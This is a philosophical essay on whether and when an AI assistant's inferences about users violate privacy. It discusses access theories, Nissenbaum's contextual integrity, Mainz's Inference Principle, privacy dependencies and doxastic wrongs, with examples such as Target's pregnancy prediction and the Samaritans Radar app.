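These definitions are about what another individual knows or believes, and a language model is not obviously an individual. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, examines the argument that data mining does not invade privacy because only machines have access to the data. The argument has some appeal, since a spam filter processes love letters and few of the people who write them would say they had lost any privacy. If the argument is right, people lose privacy only when a person reads what the software has concluded. But if an insurer's software infers that a customer is ill and raises her premium, it would be odd to say that her illness is still entirely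 private with regard to the insurer, even if no employee ever sees why the premium went up.

Müller rejects the argument because someone or something has to analyse the data, and it must be either people or machines that understand. Access by machines therefore can't justify obtaining further information. Language models make the idea that machines understand easier to take seriously than it was in 2009. When Holmov and colleagues lowered a model's internal guess about a user's income, the model suggested cheaper travel, so the guess functioned partly as a belief does in a person. This suggests that people lose privacy as soon as a model internally represents a fact about them. But a model forms such representations whenever it interprets a request, so Alice would lose privacy merely because the assistant had understood her.

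A third possibility is that Alice loses privacy when the software writes its conclusion to memory. The assistant can consult the stored note next month, much as a person can draw on a belief, and staff can look it up. Sattlecker's idea that machines can be part of an extended agent supports this answer, and so does Munch's remark that groups can know things. A note nobody has read still differs from the unopened diary, because the software has read Alice's messages and concluded that she is ill, whereas the stranger in the coffee shop had drawn no conclusions about the diary's owner.

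The table shows what each answer implies if the assistant correctly concludes that Alice has a chronic illness.

| Stage | Internal representation is enough | The software must store it | A person must read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing it | Alice loses privacy | No loss | No loss |
| Keeping it | The loss lasts longer | Alice loses privacy | No loss until someone looks |
| Stating it to Alice alone | No further loss | No further loss | No loss |
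| Acting on it | Further loss if others can work it out | Further loss if others can work it out | Loss only if a person works it out |
| Passing it on | Further loss, even if the recipient is software | Further loss once the recipient stores it | Loss once a person at the other end reads it |

Storage seems the best place for a developer to draw the line, but a conclusion should also count if it affects a decision about someone, even if the software never stores it. For example, software could infer that Alice is ill, reject her loan application for that reason, and delete the conclusion a second later.

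### Mixed theories

Some philosophers combine access with other conditions. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *To Believe or not to Believe*, hold that people lose privacy when others form a warranted belief about their personal matters or perceive those matters. The perception condition matters little for inferred facts, since someone who infers an illness has not seen it.

Herman Tavani's restricted access/limited control theory defines privacy by access and gives control a smaller role. Macnish quotes Tavani and James Moor's view that privacy "is fundamentally about protection from intrusion and information gathering by others". People manage that protection through choice, consent and correction. Tavani's example is data mining on the internet, where a company can combine records that people supplied for separate purposes and discover facts that none of the records contained. Someone who controlled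 every one of those disclosures may still need protection from the discovery. On this theory, that protection has to come from public rules about the situation as well as from each person's choices.

The philosopher Liao also defines privacy by access, but only to information within a person's "personal agential realm", a protected space in which people work out their identities, values and goals. On this view, the right to privacy entitles people to decide who may enter that space. Liao argues that the theory handles inference from aggregated data better than rival theories do. It also offers a reason to care more about some inferences than others. For example, an assistant enters this realm if it infers from a user's late-night questions that she is losing her faith, but not if it infers that she owns a dishwasher.

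### What an assistant should watch for

On the access view, an assistant should consider what each recipient would believe with and without its reply. It can tell Alice that her fevers may point to an ongoing illness, as long as nobody else is reading her screen. When a user asks why a colleague has stopped drinking, the assistant should not suggest pregnancy, because the colleague would lose privacy if the guess were right. Even a hedged answer can turn a vague suspicion into a confident belief. A refusal can have the same effect if the assistant refuses only when the signs are strong. But if the colleague has already told the user that she is pregnant, the assistant can mention it to that user without reducing her privacy.

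The assistant should also avoid storing sensitive conclusions it doesn't need, either because storing them already reduces privacy or because someone may read them later. But it can't determine from the access view alone which losses of privacy are acceptable. On that view, an unconscious user loses as much privacy if the assistant tells a paramedic that she has diabetes as she would if it told her landlord.

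## Contextual integrity: whether information flows as its setting requires

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, an action preserves privacy when the resulting flows of information conform to the legitimate norms of their setting, and violates it when they breach those norms (Nissenbaum 2019, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*). Telling a paramedic about an unconscious woman's diabetes preserves her privacy, but telling her landlord may not, because emergency medicine and renting a flat have different rules about who may learn what.

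A setting, or "context" in Nissenbaum's terms, is a domain of social life such as healthcare, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. It isn't defined by place, so two doctors who discuss their mortgages in a hospital corridor are talking as friends. Each setting has informational norms, which are rules about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. Many of these norms are unwritten. For instance, people don't usually ask co-workers what they earn, but a landlord may ask a prospective tenant about money. Nissenbaum (2007) acknowledges that others had recognised such norms before the theory had a name. One was the philosopher James Rachels, whose argument about relationships also supports control theories.

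### The five parameters

Suppose Alice tells her doctor that her fever keeps coming back. Nissenbaum thinks that judging a flow of information like this one requires specifying five things. The sender is Alice, the recipient is her doctor, and the subject is also Alice, as a patient. The information type is a symptom. The transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information flows, is that the doctor will keep it confidential and use it to treat her.

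Changing any one of the five parameters can make the flow improper. If Alice's doctor passes her symptom on to her employer, the recipient is wrong. If her employer phones the doctor to report the symptom, the sender is wrong, because the employer has no business discussing it. If Alice describes her brother's fevers instead, the subject changes, and he may not want her to share them. If the doctor asks about her salary, the information type is wrong. If the doctor sells her records to a specialist who could properly have received them in confidence, the transmission principle is wrong.

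Consent is one of many transmission principles. Others include notice, reciprocity and legal requirement. Sometimes someone other than the subject must authorise a flow, as when a judge authorises a police search. Control theories therefore describe one kind of norm, which suits only some settings.

Specifying all five parameters also exposes the flaw in arguing that surveillance cameras in public places are acceptable because anyone walking past could see the same people. Nissenbaum replies that the camera removes reciprocity, since the people on the street can't see who is watching them. Similarly, one company that records ten of your shopping trips differs from ten strangers who each glance at your shopping on a different day.

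### Judging a new practice

Nissenbaum's test for a new practice has two parts. An evaluator first describes the new flows by the five parameters and checks whether they break an entrenched norm, one that people in the setting already follow and expect others to follow. If they do, the practice is suspect but not yet judged wrong. The evaluator then compares it with the old norm by how well each serves the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of thought, and the purposes of the setting.

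Suppose a clinic starts giving patients' symptoms to a drug company's marketers. This breaks medical confidentiality, because the recipient and the terms have changed. The marketers gain, and a few patients may hear of a useful drug, but others risk embarrassment or discrimination. Beyond these competing interests, Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or stay away, which damages their own health and other people's. The practice is unacceptable because it undermines the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can count against a patient's preference for secrecy, since reporting a contagious disease to public health officials helps to stop it from spreading.

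Critics object that giving entrenched norms the benefit of the doubt makes the theory too conservative. Nissenbaum accepts that it is conservative, but defends the presumption by arguing that an established norm usually represents a compromise a society has already reached between competing interests. Nissenbaum anticipates the obvious objection that many norms are entrenched because they suit powerful people, but offers little more than a hope that careful evaluation will expose such norms.

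The objection is most serious when a practice conforms to a bad norm. In a homophobic town where neighbours freely discuss who might be gay, an assistant that joined in would break no local norm, so the theory would never get as far as evaluating the norm itself. It can avoid this result only by applying the requirement in its definition that norms be "legitimate", even when nobody has broken them. Nissenbaum's 2019 version allows this because it no longer requires comparing a new practice with an older one. But if every norm is open to evaluation, the fact that people follow a norm is much weaker evidence that the information flow is appropriate.

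### When nobody sent the fact

The parameters are harder to fill in when an assistant infers from Alice's email to her manager that she may have a chronic illness.

| Parameter | Alice tells her doctor about her fevers | The assistant infers a chronic illness from her email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice, as a patient | Nobody, or Alice without knowing it |
| Recipient | Her doctor | The assistant and the company that runs it, in an unclear role |
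| Subject | Alice | Alice |
| Information type | A symptom | A possible diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | None that Alice would recognise |

Nissenbaum uses "flow" to mean that information passes from one party to another. Alice passed on a remark about a fever, but not a diagnosis. If we count the assistant as the sender of the diagnosis it inferred, it is also the recipient.

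One of Nissenbaum's examples suggests a way around the problem. Researchers have shown that a person's network of friends on Facebook can reveal that he is gay. Suppose the norm is that Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only if he explicitly posts it. Facebook then breaks the norm if it infers his orientation from his friends, because he didn't send the information himself. We can recognize this breach without identifying a sender.

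The norms of a setting can permit an inference that the person doesn't want made. A doctor who infers kidney failure from a patient's dialysis is doing what doctors are supposed to do, even if the patient wanted to keep it from them. Theories that define privacy as control over personal information have to explain why the patient's wish doesn't matter here. Nissenbaum's theory doesn't, because it judges the inference by the norms of the setting. By the same reasoning, an assistant that Alice asks to write a sick note may infer that she is unwell, but the norms of helping with an email don't permit it to diagnose her.

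The scheme fits some later stages of an inference better than others. If the company tells an advertiser that Alice is ill, there is an ordinary sender and recipient, but if it merely keeps the conclusion, no information flows. In a survey of computer science papers that apply the theory, included in Benthall's *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018), Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum concede that the theory did not recognise how merely holding data can threaten privacy. They suggest that it may need a notion of information "stock" as well as flow.

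A similar difficulty arises when an assistant acts on a conclusion, since no new recipient learns anything when it steers Alice towards less demanding jobs. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter, for how information is used, and Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded". One reason is that a company barred from receiving another company's data can get it by buying that company. A use parameter seems necessary for assistants, because much of what they do with a conclusion happens inside a single conversation.

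### Whether a conclusion inherits the norms of its premises

Nissenbaum borrows an old puzzle about a party. A priest remarks that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been his first penitent. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows that this guest is a murderer, although neither speaker said so.

Nissenbaum calls the path from such remarks to the conclusion a data food chain, in which higher-order data are inferred from lower-order data. Purchases are lower on the chain than pregnancy, and weight and exercise habits are lower than heart disease. These positions are relative, so a conclusion from one inference can be a premise for the next.

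Companies commonly assume that the rules for the data they collect also govern whatever they infer from it. If a medical insurer may buy step counts and weights from a fitness app, then by this reasoning it may also predict customers' heart conditions and treat the predictions as freely as the step counts. The common-sense view is the reverse, that the rules for the inferred information should govern the original data. If a shop can detect pregnancy from purchases of toiletries and vitamins, people feel that it should handle records of those purchases as carefully as news of a pregnancy.

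Nissenbaum rejects both as general rules. A conclusion has its own information type, and an evaluator has to judge its flow by the norms for that type, however sound the reasoning that produced it. Information about heart disease belongs to a medical setting with strict confidentiality, even if someone could derive it from step counts. Nissenbaum compares this to making a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend on the ground that each ingredient is harmless. The danger of the bomb can also justify restricting the ingredients, as when the US government proposed in 2011 to require buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate to register. In the same way, a revealing conclusion can justify tighter rules for the data used to reach it.

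This contradicts Mainz's defence of inference from legitimately obtained information. The bomb comparison doesn't refute Mainz, who could reply that a bomb is dangerous before anyone uses it, while a conclusion that stays in someone's head may harm nobody. But it shows that starting from lawfully obtained information doesn't make every later use of a conclusion acceptable, and a company that sells predictions of heart disease is using its conclusions as well as drawing them.

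### Categories and signals without a meaning

Some conclusions have no norms because only the companies that draw them have heard of them. Data brokers, which compile and sell consumer profiles, have labeled older, less educated rural people of low net worth "rural everlasting". Nissenbaum thinks an invented category deserves the same scrutiny as a familiar one such as heart disease, since companies use both to treat people differently. An assistant's category may not even have a name, as with the numbers that Holmov and colleagues extracted from a model.

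Nissenbaum calls the signals at the bottom of the chain data primitives. They mean nothing to people until someone interprets them. Someone might interpret a dent in wet sand as a footprint, then as the footprint of a man with a limp, and finally as evidence of where an escaped prisoner went. A mouse click is an electrical pulse until someone learns that it was a search for syphilis. Temperature, light and motion readings can show where people are in a building, yet a manufacturer of heating and lighting controls insisted to researchers that privacy could not be designed into its system because its sensors recorded only those readings.

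Nissenbaum admits that this is a serious problem for the theory. People have norms about hospitals and shopping centres, but not about map coordinates. Secrecy and control theories seem to avoid the problem because they can protect any data. Nissenbaum replies that nobody defends a right to withhold every signal, and that theorists can't say which signals deserve protection without saying what the signals reveal.

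An assistant works mostly with words, which have meanings, but a conversation also contains signals that few users think of as information. No norm covers how people use commas, for example, although Zhong and colleagues found that models can identify some authors by their style. For such signals, Nissenbaum offers principles rather than a procedure. She argues that companies should let others inspect how they turn innocuous data into revealing data, and should have to show that the results do no harm, including to people about whom the conclusions are false. These principles are sensible, but they come from general ideas about accountability, and someone who defines privacy as control over information could adopt them just as easily.

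In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) criticise the view that sorting data by type is hopeless because AI can infer anything from anything. They call this view privacy nihilism and argue that it relies on taking weak evidence at face value. In one of their examples, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, then trained software to predict the results from the colours in the workers' Instagram photos. Predicting a questionnaire score falls short of detecting depression, because clinicians also use interviews, medical history and examinations to diagnose it.

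They are right that a correlation with a questionnaire is not a diagnosis, but a company may act on it anyway, and someone can lose a job because of a false label. Their other argument is more useful to a developer. Even if a rule about information types fails because software can infer a protected type from an unprotected one, rules about the other four parameters can still restrict who receives the conclusion and on what terms. For example, a developer can limit an assistant to using health conclusions only for the user's current request without predicting every way it might reach them.

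### The few who disclose

Inference also weakens consent, the most familiar transmission principle. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, explain how the US retailer Target learned to predict pregnancy. Some customers had told Target they were expecting by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for what was distinctive about those customers' purchases, then searched everyone else's records for the same pattern. Target could then infer pregnancy in women who had not chosen to disclose it, so withholding the information no longer protected them.

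Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's disclosures expose the many who share their observable traits. The two groups don't have to know each other. As the people who disclose become a more representative sample, the company gains less from asking anyone else, and refusing protects a person less.

Language models take this much further because they learn from what huge numbers of people have written about their illnesses, jobs and families. Alice can forbid a company to train on her conversations, but the model will still be able to infer what a recurring fever might mean, because other people have described theirs. Her refusal protects her only if it also limits what the model is allowed to infer about her.

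Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent as one protection among several. They point to medical research, where a review board must judge a study's risks reasonable before anyone asks a patient to consent. For an assistant, this would mean deciding which inferences are acceptable before asking users to agree to them.

### Making inference part of the flow

The missing sender is a problem only if a flow contains no more than the sender put into it. Benthall proposes a definition of flow that drops this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a message carries information about anything a suitably equipped observer could learn from it. Mud on a shoe, for example, can carry information about where someone has walked, though nobody meant it to.

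In Benthall's example, a teacher privately tells each student where they ranked in a test, with no ties. Bob learns that he came second and Eve that she came first. Eve now also knows that Bob can't have come first. Nothing passed from Bob to Eve, and neither message caused the other. The test results caused both:

Bob's message ← test results → Eve's message

Benthall separates causal flow from "nomic association", two things that people conflate when they talk about information flowing. The arrows are causal flows. The two messages are linked by a nomic association, a regular connection that lets someone who knows how the system works learn about one from the other. If the teacher deliberately gave Eve a false rank, Bob's message would stay the same, so this link isn't causal. A situated information flow is a causal flow together with the associations it has because of its place in a larger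 causal structure. Eve's message is therefore a flow from the teacher to Eve that carries information about Bob.

Benthall measures the strength of an association by mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent:

I(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that X and Y take the values x and y together, p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities, and the sum covers every pair of values. If Bob and Eve are the only students and are equally likely to come first, Eve can work out Bob's rank from her own. With logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is then one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In a class of 30 where every order is equally likely, the mutual information is log₂(30/29), or about 0.05 bits, because Eve can rule out only one of Bob's 30 possible ranks.

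On this definition, Alice is the sender after all. If she is chronically ill, her illness caused the fever and the fever caused her to write the message, so the message carries information about the illness to anyone who can recognize the signs. The problem is that she did not know she was sending it. A user's mention of her own hereditary disease is like the teacher's message to Eve. Her parents' genes affect both her and her brother, so her words carry information about him although he sent nothing. *Situated Information Flow Theory* adds that the meaning of information depends on how it was formed and what other information someone combines it with, so it does not flow like water or oil.

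The definition also handles false conclusions better than an access theory does. An association holds across a whole population, so the purchases of the 49 shoppers who were not pregnant carried the same evidence about pregnancy as those of the 100 who were. A norm against using purchases to predict pregnancy can protect both groups.

But under this definition, flows are almost impossible to avoid. Nearly every message carries a fraction of a bit about many people, and that amount can increase when someone else publishes new data. So a developer can use the definition to work out what a message reveals, but still needs a norm to decide whether the recipient should have that information. *Adaptively Regulating Privacy as Contextual Integrity* proposes that regulators combine the two by auditing flows with causal models and judging them by the social goods at stake.

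### No norms, or too many

People have had only a few years to decide what an AI assistant may conclude from an email, compared with centuries to work out what a doctor may repeat. For a new setting like this, earlier statements of the theory recommended finding an older one that resembles it. For example, Nissenbaum compared search engines with public libraries, where people also look things up and expect librarians not to report what they read.

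Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), argues that the flexibility of contextual integrity would help corporations in court, because they can afford to argue about norms in case after case and their opponents usually can't. The norms for an AI assistant are easy to dispute because they depend on what it is compared to. A secretary may remember that Alice is often ill, a doctor may look for the cause but must tell nobody, and a word processor should conclude nothing about her. A developer that wants to keep health profiles can choose the comparison that permits them.

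Nissenbaum later proposed skipping the comparison when there is no good precedent, describing the new flows by the five parameters, and evaluating them directly in terms of interests, values and purposes. This removes the temptation to pick a convenient precedent, but it relies more on judgements that people disagree about. Diamantis quotes James Rule's complaint that conscientious analysts might reach different conclusions from the same facts. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that where no norm exists, whether a flow is appropriate can be indeterminate.

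Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that developers used to build each system for one application, so they could choose protections to suit its setting. A general-purpose assistant has no single setting, since the same chatbot corrects grammar and answers medical questions. Ganesh and colleagues examined 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models and found that over three-quarters proposed methods meant for every use. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also meant for every use. The researchers recommend building assistants for particular applications instead.

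Many overlaps between settings are less troublesome than they look, because a single request can contain several flows of information, each with its own norms. Suppose Alice tells the assistant about her fever so that it can help her write an email telling her manager she can't work. Her manager needs to know about the absence but not everything she told the assistant, and an advertiser needs to know neither. The assistant can follow all of these norms at once.

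A real conflict arises when one flow of information belongs to two settings. Suppose an employer provides an assistant for work, and an employee asks it about a lump she has found. The assistant might properly keep records that the employer can inspect when it serves as a workplace tool, but not when it gives medical advice. Benthall's survey suggests giving the operator of such a platform a distinct role, with its own duties about the information that passes through. That would at least stop operators from presenting themselves as neutral channels, but someone would still have to decide what their duties are.

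People within one setting can also disagree about its norms. Surveys can measure how many people hold a norm, but a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority. At a symposium of researchers who use the theory, reported in PrivaCI (2025), Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin proposed a moral minimum for every setting. It draws on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's well-being by what they are able to do and be. A flow would be unjust if it pushed anyone below the threshold for a basic capability, such as bodily health or affiliation with others, even if it improved another capability. For example, an employer who inferred which staff were depressed could not justify this by offering them treatment if the inference also left them isolated at work.

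A minimum of this kind would bar an assistant from speculating about who is gay in the homophobic town, whatever the neighbours think. It would not settle milder disagreements, such as whether friends may guess who is dating whom. Some groups do this happily and others consider it prying, so an assistant that a user invites to join in would still have to work out which kind of group it was in.

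## Is the wrong in drawing the conclusion or in what follows?

Philosophers disagree about whether software can wrong a woman just by inferring something private about her, such as whom she is dating. Some think the inference can violate her right to privacy even if nobody ever uses it. Others think she has no complaint until someone repeats the conclusion or acts on it.

### Conclusions from public posts

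In 2014, the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched an app called Radar. Anyone on Twitter could sign up, and Radar would monitor the public tweets of everyone that user followed. If it found signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, it alerted the user that the person "could be going through a tough time". Samaritans did not inform the people whose tweets it monitored or ask for their consent. It explained that the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Within days, petitioners accused Radar of breaching people's privacy by collecting and sharing sensitive information about their mental health. Samaritans suspended the app, then withdrew it permanently nine days after the launch.

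Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, trace the charity's reasoning to Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson held that if you leave a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it, you waive your right that they not look at it, even if you left it there by accident. By the same logic, visitors may infer whatever they can from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that people can waive a right only on purpose. Carelessness can only make it impossible for other people to fulfil some of their duties. If your neighbours quarrel so loudly that you can't help hearing them, you do nothing wrong by hearing them, but you can still avoid listening closely or repeating what they said.

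The same goes for inference. Suppose a famous actress, Annabel, has a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. To encourage people to donate DNA for research, she posts her own genetic code online under her name, unaware that a specialist could detect the disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, detects it and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her genetic code but not her diagnosis, so Rumbold and Wilson conclude that she still has a right to privacy about the diagnosis and that Brian violates it.

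Suppose that Annabel never posts her DNA but meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he works out her disorder from the stories she tells. Rumbold and Wilson accept that if Holmes knows she wants to keep her condition private, he infringes her right merely by trying to deduce it, even if he tells nobody. This is less extreme than it sounds. People often can't help drawing a conclusion, as when a friend says he spent the summer training as a chef and you can tell from one mouthful of his food that he didn't. The right also covers only facts about a person's life, not judgements of character. An infringement can be justified too, for instance if you tell your family that your sister has lost her job so that they can support her. Finally, people have to hold back only when they have reason to think that the subject would want to keep the fact private, so Brian could have announced the colour of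 Annabel's eyes.

Because of this last condition, Rumbold and Wilson approve of a project that tried to detect flu from people's tweets. Flu carries no stigma, and people who tweet about their cold symptoms evidently don't mind who knows. Rumbold and Wilson think Radar was a violation because most people would want to keep suicidal thoughts private. Saving a life arguably justifies an infringement if anything does, but Radar alerted any follower who signed up, and a follower could be a bully as easily as a friend.

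Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, agrees that people can have privacy rights over inferences, especially sensitive and unpredictable ones, but thinks a duty not to think certain thoughts goes too far. Hanin also argues that someone can forfeit a right to privacy through carelessness, if she ignores a fairly substantial risk that she knew or should have known about, takes no reasonable precautions, and would unduly burden others if they had to act as though she still had the right. Annabel could forfeit her right in this way, since a genetic code can obviously reveal a genetic disorder. Alice has not forfeited hers, because she had no reason to expect her assistant to infer a chronic illness when she told it she had a fever "again", and its developer could easily avoid recording that conclusion.

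Hanin's other objection concerns minorities. Suppose an English villager who knows nothing about Orthodox Judaism shares a photograph of a married Orthodox woman with her hair uncovered. Rumbold and Wilson think he does not violate her right if he could not reasonably have known that she would mind, although they add that people should consider whether a subject might belong to a minority. Hanin replies that this leaves people with unusual wishes unprotected through no fault of their own. He thinks the villager does violate her right, though he is not to blame, and owes her an apology. An assistant has less excuse than the villager because its training text describes the customs of many groups.

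### The Inference Principle

Mainz rejects this whole approach. Mainz's Inference Principle holds that an agent who "obtains some information legitimately" can "make any inference she wants based on the information" and do so "without violating anyone's right to privacy". The principle applies to companies as well as people, and to inferences a computer makes for them. It permits the doctor to infer kidney failure from dialysis, and the neighbour to infer a man's politics from his truck.

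The principle permits less than it seems to, because it covers only people who obtained the original information legitimately. Mainz is willing to concede that companies may have obtained much of the data they analyse illegitimately. Mainz also suggests that the doctor would have obtained the answer by deception if he had asked about dialysis knowing that the patient didn't see the connection and wouldn't want the doctor to learn about his kidneys. A developer might also be obtaining information by deception if it knows what its assistant can infer from everyday remarks and keeps this from its users.

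Mainz supports the principle by saying that information is "closed under entailment", so a person who waives her right over some information also waives it over anything others infer from it. A set of claims is closed under entailment if it includes everything that must be true when those claims are true. For example, a man who tells you he has two sons and a daughter can hardly object to your knowing that he has at least three children.

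Even the dialysis case doesn't fit this pattern, because the patient's remark does not entail that his kidneys have failed. To conclude that, the doctor must add a fact from a textbook, and the patient had no right over the textbook to waive. In the truck case, the added premise is a correlation that a computer found in other people's data. Alice's assistant similarly relies on what huge numbers of strangers have written about being ill. Even if Alice waived her rights over everything her words entail, she would not have waived them over what the assistant can infer by combining her words with what those strangers wrote.

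Most of an assistant's conclusions are also only probable. Mainz thinks it makes no difference whether an inference is deductive, but the appeal to entailment works only for deduction. A conclusion entailed by some premises still follows when more premises are added, whereas new information can make a probable conclusion unlikely. A shopper who bought the two products associated with pregnancy had a 67% chance of being pregnant, but if the retailer learns that she is 70, the chance falls to almost nothing. Her purchases made pregnancy more likely, but they never contained the information that she was pregnant.

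Mainz has a better argument, modelled on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of property. Nozick held that a distribution of goods, however unequal, is just if it arose from a just situation through just steps. Mainz argues that if every step that led to a conclusion was legitimate, it is hard to see how reaching the conclusion could violate a right. But inference is itself one of the steps, and Rumbold and Wilson dispute whether it is legitimate. The argument therefore needs other support, which Mainz finds in the common view that merely having a thought can't violate anyone's rights. On this view, even racist thoughts violate no rights until someone acts on them.

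Mainz also replies to Rumbold and Wilson that some philosophers regard consent as an act of communication, which implies that people can waive a right by what they say, whatever they intended. Mainz adds that a duty not to infer would demand too much. Suppose Tim knows which trucks Republicans drive, and knows that he won't be able to stop himself from guessing how his new neighbour Jones votes. He would have a duty to look away from Jones's truck and to cover his ears when Jones described it. If Tim lacked the logical skills to make the inference, he would have a duty not to take a logic course.

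These duties are absurd for a neighbour but not for a company. A company chooses what to train its software to predict, and a rule against building a detector of sexual orientation would leave its employees free to think whatever they like. Mainz points out that in the truck case the computer draws the conclusion, so the principle does not depend on any special status for thoughts. But this weakens the case for the principle, because training and running a model are actions, which freedom of thought does not protect.

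Mainz does not fully answer one objection. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) argues there is no principled reason to treat statistical inference differently from looking into someone's safe with an X-ray device. The concerns that make the X-ray objectionable, such as the danger that someone will misuse what it reveals, also apply to the inference. Statistics may justify only a high degree of confidence, but Munch thinks people have an interest in "credal privacy", which concerns how confident others are about their private affairs. Mainz briefly suggests that people object to the X-ray and not to the statistics because only the statistics start from legitimate information. This explains why nobody minds Tim's guess about Jones, but it is less convincing when a company collects data to discover what people are hiding from it.

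### When one person's disclosure exposes another

Mainz also considers the objection that your friends' disclosures can't entitle Facebook to infer your politics. Mainz replies that if that violated your rights, people would violate each other's rights all the time, since almost anything we say about ourselves can reveal something about someone else. If Facebook does wrong, it may be by using its conclusions to manipulate voters.

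In an example from Munch and Mainz's *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Peter learns from a DNA test that he has a hereditary predisposition to heart disease and posts the news on social media. Within minutes, his identical twin, Carl, calls him, furious. Carl took a similar test years ago and told nobody, because the result would have revealed Peter's predisposition too. Now everyone who sees Peter's post and knows that they are identical twins can infer Carl's. This link between the twins is a privacy dependency, meaning that others can infer personal information about one person from what someone else shares. One could also blame the friends who draw the inference.

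Munch and Mainz argue that people who share information about themselves generally don't violate anyone's right to privacy. They start from the idea that a right can impose duties on people only if those people can find out what the duties require. Suppose Miles is worried about his brother's odd behaviour and describes it to a friend, taking care not to mention anything medical. The friend, who has read a lot of medical journals, works out what is wrong with the brother. If Miles had a duty not to say anything that allowed such inferences, he would have broken it without any way of knowing. The same duty would lead other people to keep quiet for fear of inferences their listeners would never have made.

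The same reasoning applies to what others infer about a person. Milton tells his friend Miriam where he went on holiday, and she infers several things he would never have told her. If telling her one fact waived his rights over everything she could infer from it, he would have given her permissions he could not foresee. Munch and Mainz therefore conclude that sharing a fact does not waive any right one may have against inferences from it. This contradicts the appeal to entailment in Mainz's earlier paper. The Inference Principle could still be true, but only if people have no right against such inferences to begin with.

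The authors treat genetic information as an exception. Almost everyone knows that relatives share genes, so Peter could have foreseen that his post would expose Carl, and may have wronged him. They also think that an organisation that publishes an anonymised database must guard against attempts to identify the people in it, because the organisation can learn about the risks from previous attacks. A developer resembles this organisation much more than it resembles Miles. It can test what an assistant infers from ordinary conversations before releasing it, while users have to guess.

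Munch and Mainz also suggest that those who routinely exploit privacy dependencies may sometimes have a duty not to, and that laws may have to limit the damage, as they do for other risky activities that affect outsiders. A user who tells an assistant about her own hereditary disease may owe her brother some care about who else hears of it. But the company that runs the assistant is responsible if it chooses to record the brother's risk in a profile of him.

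### Can a belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers accept the view Mainz finds so implausible, that a thought can wrong another person. A doxastic wrong is a wrong done to someone by believing something about them, apart from any words or actions. In a well-known example, a man who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception where someone spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it, and he can see in her eyes that she thinks he has been drinking. She has good evidence and hasn't said a word, but he may still feel that she has wronged him.

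In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) distinguishes doxastic wronging from moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect whether someone's evidence justifies a belief. On this view, the wife might need better evidence to conclude that her husband has relapsed than that he had fish for dinner, because a mistake about his drinking would hurt him more.

Moral encroachment offers limited help with privacy. It protects people from conclusions drawn from too little evidence, as when a retailer wrongly takes a shopper to be pregnant. But a woman hiding a pregnancy also needs protection from people who have excellent evidence and are right. Doxastic wronging can cover accurate beliefs, but Basu grounds it in the role beliefs play in relationships. The wife's suspicion hurts because a marriage depends on trust. It is less clear that Alice has a relationship with a company's software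 that its conclusions could damage.

Munch connects belief to privacy more directly, arguing that the right to privacy sometimes gives other people a duty to suspend judgement about someone's private affairs. Thomson claims that nobody violates the right simply by knowing something, but Munch replies that the interests behind the right still matter once someone has the evidence. If a woman has an interest in deciding who learns of her pregnancy, a colleague can frustrate it by inferring the pregnancy from what he has already noticed, just as he can by reading her medical records. Munch admits that this argument depends on controversial claims about belief, and invites anyone who finds the conclusion excessive to reconsider the theories of privacy that lead to it.

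In *Analogous Wrongs*, Schneider (2024) compares privacy violations to direct discrimination, treating someone worse for an illicit reason such as race. In Schneider's view, a person violates someone's privacy by knowing or believing something about them based on illicit reasons. An assistant would then have to consider what it bases a conclusion on as well as what the conclusion is about. It could infer that a user is short of money from his question about delaying a rent payment, but perhaps not from his working-class dialect.

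### Conclusions that designers can shape

A common objection to duties about belief is that people can't choose what to believe. The wife can't smell wine and decide not to suspect anything. On this view, people can choose where to look and what to do afterwards, but acquiring information is something that happens to them. Munch accepts that people have a duty to suspend judgement only if they have enough control over their beliefs to do so.

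This objection doesn't excuse developers, because they have considerable, though imperfect, control over an assistant's conclusions. They can train it not to pursue certain conclusions, keep those conclusions out of its memory, and limit their effect on its answers. Designing a system is also an action, so even someone who thinks that beliefs can't wrong people or violate their rights can hold developers responsible for the conclusions their system reaches.

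Critics also object that morality shouldn't require people to misjudge evidence. If the signs make a pregnancy 95% likely, someone who refuses to think it likely is making a mistake. This objection is more serious for an assistant. Suppose a user mentions nausea and a missed period, then asks about taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. An assistant that could not consider pregnancy might fail to warn her.

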